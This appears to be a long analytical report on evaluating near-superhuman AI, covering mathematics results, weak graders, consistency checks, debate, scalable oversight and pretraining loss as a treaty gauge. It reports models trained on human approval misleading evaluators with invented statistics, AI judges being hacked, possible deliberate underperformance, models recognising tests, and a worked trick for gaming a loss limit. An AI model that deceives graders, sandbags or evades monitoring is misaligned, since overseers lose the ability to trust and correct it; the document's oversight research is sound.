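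The test covers only sequences, so a system might become extraordinarily good at extending them without becoming a better scientist. Hernández-Orallo also acknowledges that the items lean towards English and Western culture. Evaluators would have to test experts before they could call any number of bits superhuman. The method is promising as a warning because its items have a known order, unlike a list of open problems, but it would need many more items and a wider range of tasks before a treaty could depend on it.

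Genewein and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to design a practical benchmark for general superhuman intelligence, as opposed to performance on isolated tasks. Mathematics is therefore the best available evidence of what happens when AI surpasses the experts, but people disagree about how well this evidence generalizes to other fields.

### Whether mathematics is an early sign for other fields

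Even within mathematics, AI ability is uneven. In August, Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, argued that models could not yet be better than all humans at every part of the subject, because if they were, their speed would have produced a flood of results. Something like that flood arrived two months later, but in late October dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimated a personal productivity gain of only about 50%. AI could do in minutes some work that used to take hours, but it was still bad at other parts of the job, which includes thinking of theorems and making the results clear.

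AI's success in mathematics is better explained by models' skill at answering questions that someone has already stated precisely than by a skill mainly at finding counterexamples, which is a common explanation. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results in djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They made up 21% of OpenAI's October release. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), sees very little evidence that models can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics.

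Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, accepts much of Ord's point, but by November 2026 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. He shortened his forecast after watching AI advance in mathematics and similar fields for three months. An AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven chosen in 2000 as among the hardest in mathematics, in 88 hours without the abilities that Ord finds missing.

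Patel argues that those abilities matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want proofs partly to understand their subject, whereas AI developers mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and they can use a successful recipe without a theory of why it works. Patel also thinks that many advances in AI come from persistence and connecting known ideas, the same strengths that models have shown in mathematics.

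Mathematics is an imperfect guide to AI research because its results are easier to check. A computer can check even an enormous proof in less than an hour, and the result is final. An AI researcher often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one. But compared with most sciences, AI research has measurable results and fast experiments, so mathematics is still a reasonable guide to it.

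Success in mathematics is a much poorer guide to a system's ability in medicine or politics. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on living organisms and societies have to run in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately, and greater intelligence doesn't remove that limit. Models also did worse than people on METR's tasks that call for judgement. Claude Fable 5.2, released 11 days before the Riemann proof, matched professionals on only 41% of freelance projects. A system can far exceed the best experts on problems whose answers are easy to check while still falling short of ordinary professionals on work that is harder to check.

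Many people named mathematics as a warning sign in advance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He objects to people who now dismiss the achievement and choose a new sign. His objection is fair, but those scientists may have been wrong about what such problems require, just as many people wrongly thought that chess required general intelligence. Mathematics draws on far more knowledge than chess, though, and the models that do it can also write software and essays, so the chess precedent weakens the case for alarm but doesn't refute it.

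To test whether superhuman results in mathematics are a preview of similar results in other fields, evaluators could rank fields by how long an answer takes to check and record how far superhuman results have spread toward the slowest ones. If these results remain confined to proofs and programs, Ord's caution looks right. If they appear in fields where a check takes weeks, the case for general capability becomes much stronger.

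Progress in mathematics was also fast. In June 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model had answered six or seven of ten research-level questions correctly. The Riemann proof came about five months later, and 16 months after AI systems had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If AI progressed as quickly in another field, evaluators who waited for a system to match the field's leading experts might have only months before it far surpassed those experts.

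## Judging work that evaluators cannot fully check

The proof assistant Lean can check a proof that no human can follow, but most intellectual work has no such checker. Someone has to judge a treatment plan, a legal opinion or a research proposal. Once a system surpasses the best experts, every available judge is weaker than the system, so evaluators need to know how far they can rely on a weaker judge.

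### What a weaker grader can still do

A grader who could not have produced an answer may still be able to verify it. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, answered only 15.7% of the mathematics questions correctly. But when it judged other models' answers, its verdicts matched those of a much stronger model 95.3% of the time. The comparison may overstate GPT-3.5's skill as a judge, because models judged answers to questions they had written themselves, and its own questions were probably easier.

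Sometimes graders can check only parts of the work. A programmer who can't follow a long program may run it on a few inputs and see whether the results are right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which some wrong programs passed every one of the three to five tests that the human evaluators had written for them.

A wrong answer may also persuade an evaluator. In the same experiment, a model used invented economic statistics to defend a wrong answer about open-access publishing. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

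When graders cannot fully check a system's work, they may credit the system with an ability it lacks or miss one it has. Developers who use graders in training worry more about the first error, because rewarding wrong answers teaches a model to produce more of them. The second is usually worse when grades are used to warn that a system is nearing a forbidden level of capability, because missing a real ability can let training continue past that level, while crediting an absent one leads to an unnecessary pause. A model might also deliberately underperform, which would make its results understate what it can do.

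### How often graders are wrong

Wen and colleagues measured how well people judge models' answers before and after the models are trained to win human approval. They trained two small models with reinforcement learning, using automatic stand-ins for human approval as rewards. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, and they could see the passage and the model's argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

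| Task | Reward in training | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Imitates people's ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading | Imitates general preferences between chatbots | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

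Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models barely improved at the tasks. In the first row, people judged the trained model's work less accurately than if they had guessed at random. They spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect rewards probably caused the problem.

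The models were small and the evaluators were rushed. People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers for the reading task, so the evaluators might have done much better with a few hours each. But extra time helps only if evaluators can eventually understand the work, and experts judging a superhuman system might never be able to.

Similar results have since appeared with AI judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with an AI judge's approval as the reward. The judges accepted more and more answers, while accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less severely. The gap in ability between judge and model did not explain how soon the fooling began. However, nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so this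 result provides little evidence about much weaker judges.

An inspectorate should keep its own graders out of the developer's training process. This gives only partial protection, because the models Wen and colleagues trained with automatic rewards still misled real people.

Grading errors can also create a false trend. Suppose a system gets a fraction *s* of its answers right, and graders accept right answers at a rate *t* and wrong ones at a rate *f*. Its measured score is

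*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*.

If a system is right 40% of the time and graders accept 90% of its right answers, a rise in the share of wrong answers they accept from 29.6% to 47.9%, as happened in the programming task, lifts its measured score from 54% to 65% even though the system hasn't improved.

Evaluators who know both rates can calculate the true figure as (score − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's two rates into its estimates in a more elaborate way, and lets them differ between kinds of output. In the example, *t* − *f* is only 0.42 after training, so the correction more than doubles any error in the measured score. Evaluators also have to measure the rates on work whose quality they already know, which mostly comes from people or weaker systems. The rates may be different for a new system with a new style of argument.

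Careful experts make fewer errors, but their grading takes a lot of time. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well AI models grade university-level proofs, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that checking a frontier research paper may not be much easier than writing it. It describes a hypothetical AI that produces 100 papers a day, far more than mathematicians could read.

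AI graders can keep up with that volume, and they do well on average. The grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gave models average marks that correlated closely with those of human experts (0.96 on basic competition problems and 0.93 on advanced ones). The paper still recommends that people verify individual results. This is sensible because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), an AI grader scored 10.8% of solutions more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. Some of the overrated proofs had all the expected sections but rested on a false central claim. The grader erred most often on solutions by o3, the model it was built on.

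Recent models are still unreliable at checking research proofs. *SnapJudge* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rate proofs from withdrawn submissions to a machine-learning conference. The model flagged 12 of 17 proofs in which reviewers had found a flaw, and two of 13 that reviewers had described as correct. The sample is small, but the model missed nearly a third of the flawed proofs, so its approval alone isn't enough to certify a proof.

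### Consistency checks

Even when evaluators can't tell whether an answer is right, they may be able to tell that several answers can't all be right. For example, a forecaster who gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalizes this. Evaluators choose a relation *P* between questions and a relation *Q* between answers, such that whenever *P* holds for the questions, *Q* must hold for the true answers. If *P* holds but a system's answers break *Q*, at least one of them is wrong, though the evaluators may not know which.

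"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests whether the ratings given by Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, contradict each other. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Among 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. In one position from a master-level game, playing Leela's own recommended move cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero.

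Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced such failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them. A program that deliberately looked for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so an evaluator who samples at random may judge a system too favourably.

The language models of the time did much worse. The probabilities a model gives to an outcome and its opposite should add up to one, for example that more than half of US senators will be women in 2035 and that they won't. GPT-4's totals were off by more than 0.2 on 11% of such pairs. It also broke Bayes' rule, which requires P(*A* given *B*) × P(*B*) to equal P(*B* given *A*) × P(*A*). The two products differed by more than 0.04 on 59% of the sets tested. In a legal test with 1,560 suspects, there were 78 to whom GPT-3.5 denied bail but would have granted it if their criminal records had been worse.

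A later paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measures inconsistency partly by arbitrage, the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, a trader can sell it a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out one dollar whatever happens. Using guaranteed profit as the measure puts different kinds of inconsistency on one scale.

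Consistency is a poor measure of ability, though. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question can pass the checks on opposites, rephrasings and Bayes' rule without knowing anything about the subject. Leela fails some checks and still beats every human. The checks guard against crediting a system with reliable judgment it lacks, but an evaluator who took every failure as weakness would miss real ability.

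Developers could also train a model to pass the known checks. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large failures on the check that uses opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large failures on the check that uses rephrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. An inspectorate should therefore keep secret both its questions and some of the kinds of check it uses.

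### Models that attack each other's answers

Critique-based benchmarking gives people a smaller job than judging a whole answer. AI models look for errors, and people settle only narrow disputes, such as whether a counterexample really refutes a particular step. The procedure of Marro and colleagues has four steps:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. The other models try to show that the question is badly posed or the answer wrong, and if any of them succeeds, the question is dropped.
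2. Every other model answers the question.
3. The author either accepts each answer or points to a specific fault. The two models can argue about it for up to five turns each.
4. A panel of models that took no part in the dispute votes on the claim. Unless the vote is unanimous, people decide.

An answer counts as correct if nobody has proved it wrong, so the test needs no answer key. Nobody has to rate the questions for difficulty either, because a statistical model like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together from the wins and losses.

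Marro and colleagues ran the test on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which produced 352 questions and 2,464 question-answer pairs. The panel failed to settle disputes about the answer in only 44 of those pairs. People spent about 90 hours adjudicating. The resulting ranking agreed well with the models' results on three mathematics competitions (correlations of 0.82 to 0.85) and hardly changed when weak models replaced the human adjudicators.

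The method works only if wrong answers contain a fault that someone can demonstrate from a short excerpt, at least one critic finds it, and the judges do not uphold false accusations. Proofs and programs usually meet the first condition. A policy proposal may not, since its main fault could be something it leaves out.

Marro and colleagues checked whether errors were slipping past the critics by looking for contradictions between surviving answers to the same question. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, found contradictions in 4.2% of 3,779 pairs of answers. The rate was 14 to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest models. These results are encouraging, but two answers can agree because they share the same mistake.

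AI models share mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one AI judge made 92 errors in grading answers to health questions, and three other models gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 28%. On the 12 errors where the first judge was most confident, the other models gave the same wrong verdict 32 times out of 36. A majority vote of the three never beat the best single judge, although that judge had an advantage because it was chosen after the results were known.

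Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. The transcript study described earlier, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, also found diminishing returns from extra comparisons because its judges' biases were systematic. An inspectorate that used critique-based benchmarking should therefore send people the split verdicts and a random sample of the unanimous ones.

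Critiques mainly guard against crediting a model with an ability it lacks. They also give some protection against overlooking an ability it has, because a critic has to show a specific fault and the answering model can reply. But a critic can also win by showing that an answer is too obscure to verify within the time allowed. This rule is reasonable for comparing today's models, but under it a superhuman system could lose points for correct answers that the judges can't follow. Inspectors should count those cases separately and treat them as possible signs of unusual ability.

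The test also has a ceiling. No model answers its own questions, so the strongest checkpoint faces only questions from weaker models. If it were far ahead of them, it would answer nearly all of their questions correctly, and its score would no longer show the size of its lead. It could still write questions that no other model can answer, but then those weaker models would have to check its answers. The method can show that a checkpoint has moved ahead of its predecessors, but not how close it is to superhuman ability, because the test has no human reference point.

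### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than people. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so the judge could get the right answer even if it couldn't work it out alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people, who chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, which might be the false one.

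Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Starting accuracy was low partly by design, because about half of the participants held a mistaken belief about the topic. Even with debate, accuracy was only a little better than guessing between two statements.

Combining several people's judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having participants discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further. Because even the best arrangement was wrong about a third of the time, an inspectorate could use debate to improve a judgment but not to certify that the judgment is correct.

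Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and accuracy for the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. They tested this on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where they could check every verdict. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer improved the judge's performance in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as it did without the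 critic, so debate mainly kept it from crediting the proposer with an ability it lacked.

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. One judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but evaluators can use problems with known answers to test in advance whether a critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

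Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and Elasky and colleagues found no measurable gain from rebuttals. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found the same when debates with a normal judge were used to train models. With a deliberately weakened judge, however, one extra rebuttal nearly made up for the weakness. Evaluators may therefore need longer debates as the systems they judge exceed their own abilities by a wider margin.

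Weak judges may also do better if the models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did 2.8 to 3.7% worse for stronger ones. The comparison used only one pair of models, so it supports trying both formats rather than preferring one.

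### What happens as the gap grows

How well people can oversee superhuman systems depends largely on how quickly a judge's reliability falls as the system gets further ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this by having many models play both judge and debater. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This is encouraging for oversight, but on another set of questions, judges' results were mostly flat.

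Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance of success for a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but also adds chances of failure, because every step has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger of two chess players would expect to score 91 points in 100 games, the calculated success rate for oversight through debate was 51.7%. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

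The figure comes from curves fitted to old models, and better debate formats might raise it. It is still a poor basis for a treaty, because a superintelligence could be much more than 400 points above its human judges. Evaluators would do better to measure the decline themselves, by having progressively weaker judges assess a system whose answers the evaluators can check. They could then avoid relying on judges across a wider gap than they have tested.

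### Abilities that graders fail to recognise

Consistency checks, critiques and debates mainly look for faults, so they are better at preventing undeserved credit than at revealing unrecognised ability. Treating human work as the standard can lead evaluators to miss such ability. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI proofs with human ones and flagged 29 errors. Human experts overturned three of these because the judge had faulted the AI proofs for omitting a case that the longer human proof included, though the AI proofs were correct without it.

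Graders can reduce this error by accepting unfamiliar methods. *QEDBENCH* told its experts to give full marks to any logically complete proof, even if it differed from the reference solution. Evaluators should also let a system try again after a mistake, because its first attempt may understate what it can do. In the proof-style study, the AI later produced correct proofs in all 26 cases where the experts had confirmed an error.

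Research taste is harder to grade fairly because there is no logical standard to check it against. Evaluators have to treat the experts' own preferences as the correct answers, as in the TASTE comparison.

Evaluators can sometimes wait for the results of a system's work instead of judging the work itself. People can't reliably judge Leela's individual moves, but they can see that it wins. Evaluators could similarly ask a system for forecasts and score them after the events, or carry out its experimental designs and compare the results with those from experts' designs. This guards against both errors, since neither persuasive writing nor an unfamiliar style changes the outcome. But a forecast about next year takes a year to score, and a clinical trial can take several. Evaluators who need an answer during training can use only tasks whose results arrive within the lead time.

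## Pretraining loss as a gauge during training

Pretraining loss is a model's average error on held-out text. Developers already calculate it throughout pretraining, and unlike benchmarks, time horizons and expert judgments, it doesn't require the system to attempt tasks or anyone to grade the results. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses since 2022 and proposed that developers use the measure to set shared limits. Anthropic replied twelve days later with its own models' losses and a list of objections.

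### How to calculate the loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a loss. For each position, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take its natural logarithm, and reverse the sign. The average over all *N* tokens is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity:

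loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*.

Suppose the held-out text begins "The kettle" and continues "is on the stove".

| True next token | Probability the model gave it | Contribution, −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| is | 50% | 0.69 |
| on | 10% | 2.30 |
| the | 80% | 0.22 |
| stove | 25% | 1.39 |

The contributions add up to 4.61, so the loss is 4.61/4, or 1.15. The perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

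The loss also measures how well a model could compress a file. A compression program can use the model's predictions to give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. The average code is then about loss/0.69 bits long. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and a recent model reached about 0.76. A million tokens of that text would shrink to about 179 kilobytes with GPT-3.5's predictions and about 137 kilobytes with the recent model's.

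In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that better compression is the main source of a model's intelligence and that most other techniques only make use of it. For example, understanding what a program does helps a model predict the program's next line. If he is right, the loss measures something more fundamental than the score on any particular test does.

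### Why loss appeals to evaluators

An inspector can follow the loss during a run. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end, and the loss then falls faster, so the inspector should compare a checkpoint with checkpoints from the same stage of earlier runs.

Pretraining loss can also measure improvement beyond human performance. Each prediction is checked against the actual text, so grading the model doesn't require anyone more capable than it. The loss can't fall to zero, because some text is impossible to predict perfectly, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. Nobody knows exactly how low it can go.

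Loss is also unusually predictable. When developers use more compute, it tends to follow a curve of the form

loss = *E* + *A* / *C*<sup>*α*</sup>,

where *C* is the compute, *E* is the floor, and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. In one set of experiments, researchers predicted the loss of a run from others that used 300 times less compute.

Suppose the floor is 0.50, *α* is 0.05, and a run has reached a loss of 0.80. Ten times the compute would multiply the 0.30 above the floor by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, and bring the loss to about 0.77. If the developer of that larger run reported 0.70 instead, it must have found a better method or used more compute than it declared, and an inspector would want to know which.

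Because pretraining loss is predictable, a developer could tell an inspectorate the expected loss before a run begins, which could provide lead time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

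### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from the company's own code. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and GPT-5.2's, almost three years later, was barely different. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

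According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models in that range to be better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make the other instruments less reliable at a time when developers need them more.

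His remedy is a set of "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree on a first limit and on a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and none would cross the limit until they had reached the milestone. A second limit would follow. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff soon clarified that this wasn't yet a specific proposal.

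In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published losses and estimated from the data where the lines meet. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

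The timing of an alarm depends heavily on the choice of trend. With a decline of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in about six. At 0.022 a year, the same declines would take about 2.7 and 3.6 years.

### Why the curve bent in 2026

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI caught up after a long delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, then put two years of research into use at once. By then OpenAI also had much more compute than its earlier runs had used. GPT-6.2 Astra came about five or six months after Spud, and outside estimates are that the largest training runs last three to four months, so there was time for another, larger run. gw criticises METR for leaving out this explanation, which gw considers the default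 that any alternative must improve on.

The published numbers fit this account well. The slow early trend averages a drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a long stretch of almost no change, so part of the sevenfold acceleration is just the end of that stall. A backlog of old ideas also runs out, so an evaluator who extended the 2026 trend for several years would predict dangerous loss levels too early. If AI systems have instead begun to speed up research, the fast trend could continue or become faster.

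A chart of loss against time can't show how much of the fall came from more compute and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. An inspectorate would want that chart too, because inspectors can count chips but can't see a new method from outside.

The bend might also be partly an artefact of the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small, but a small sample alone is unlikely to produce a bend, because all 13 models predicted the same text and an unusually hard or easy sample would affect them all. A bias that grows over time is a more serious possibility. Ord points out that developers now train their models on more code, so the newest models could be much better at predicting code without being much better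 at predicting anything else.

Evidence from other models makes this less likely. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models with public weights on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and the paper's main result was about the same with each. But OpenAI's training data may have shifted towards code more sharply than these models' data did.

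Anthropic's curve is a better check because it comes from a different company and different text. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR suggests that part of the difference between the companies comes from earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Both curves would be explained by a real but moderate acceleration that looks larger at OpenAI because a stall there had ended.

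METR researchers noted on December 5 that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own capability index showed the same bend. They tentatively suggest that this is because models also differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays almost the same. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in this way until 2025 and mainly through pretraining in 2026, capability could have risen steadily throughout. An evaluator who watched only the loss would have seen almost no progress in the years when reasoning models arrived, and then sudden, rapid progress.

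### Abilities that the loss misses

Kaplan's main objection concerns those years. Reinforcement learning happens after pretraining, so whatever ability it adds to a model doesn't change the pretraining loss. He supports this with pairs of numbers, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) relays. The second number in each pair is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Kind of model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
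|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Non-reasoning | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Reasoning | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Reasoning | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, so a limit based on loss would have restricted it first. But o3 scores 12 points higher on the AECI. GPT-4o and o3 show the largest contrast, with almost the same loss but scores 22 points apart. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

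The table also contains some evidence that loss is a useful gauge. Of the two non-reasoning models, the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher, and o3, which has a slightly lower loss than o1, also scores higher. So loss may rank models fairly well when their post-training is similar. Four models are too few to establish this, and an evaluator would rarely know whether two developers' post-training was similar.

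Ivanov estimated how much models with public weights improve without any change in loss. The sample included 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its loss and release date, which together explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best models with public weights improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress did not require a lower loss.

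A cap on loss would therefore at most have halved the speed of progress for these models. After two years under a fixed cap, new models would be about 14 points better, slightly more than the best models with public weights gained in one year without a cap. Ivanov doubts that the estimate carries over exactly to the leading companies. The estimate could easily be too low for a world with a cap, because developers who couldn't reduce the loss any further would put more money and compute into other ways of improving their models.

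### How a limit could be gamed or backfire

Developers usually have a reason to make their models look good on a test, but a limit on how low the loss may go would give them a reason to raise the measured loss, which is easy to do. Ivanov notes that a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is.

A milder version of the trick would be enough to evade a limit. Suppose a developer trains its model to give a probability of one in a billion to a punctuation mark that makes up 1% of the test text. Each occurrence contributes 20.7 to the sum, so the average rises by about 0.21. A model whose loss should be 0.69, inside the range Pachocki is worried about, would appear to have a loss of 0.90, about the level of GPT-4 in 2023. The developer could probably reverse the change with a little more training.

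An inspector who examined the loss token by token would catch such a crude trick, but subtler methods are harder to detect. Kaplan mentions that developers can change the measured loss through what they include in training and how they format the evaluation. For example, a developer could leave most of the code out of pretraining, pass a test made of code, and then add the code later and call it post-training. The rules would have to define where pretraining ends, and inspectors would need secret test text from many fields. Davidmanheim thinks the loss of a pretrained model is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though he agrees that deliberately sabotaging it on a known dataset would be trivial.

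Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss might lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This concern is worth taking seriously because the models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to win approval for wrong answers. A model that got most of its ability from reinforcement learning could be harder to trust than an equally capable one that got more of it from pretraining.

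A limit on loss would also not restrict research. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that developers would keep discovering better training methods while they waited. Once the limit rose, or if someone stole the methods and ignored it, the next model could be far more capable than any tested before. He prefers limits on compute, but the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year. A limit on loss accounts for this because it applies whether the lower loss comes from more chips or better methods.

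### The measures Anthropic prefers

Kaplan proposes tracking several indicators together. According to oaoage's summary, they cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other developers and keep supporting outside evaluators who audit developers. Kaplan describes the available evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

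Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds three measures of the company itself: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems so they can check such figures.

These indicators are more directly related than loss to the dangers a treaty is meant to address. A model that can evade monitoring is dangerous whatever its loss. But evaluators can measure most of these abilities only after at least some post-training, and the company-level measures describe the company's past work rather than the model now in training. Loss is the only proposed measure available from the first day of a run, so it makes sense to use it as an early reading and the others to interpret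 it.

### Comparing developers with different tokenizers

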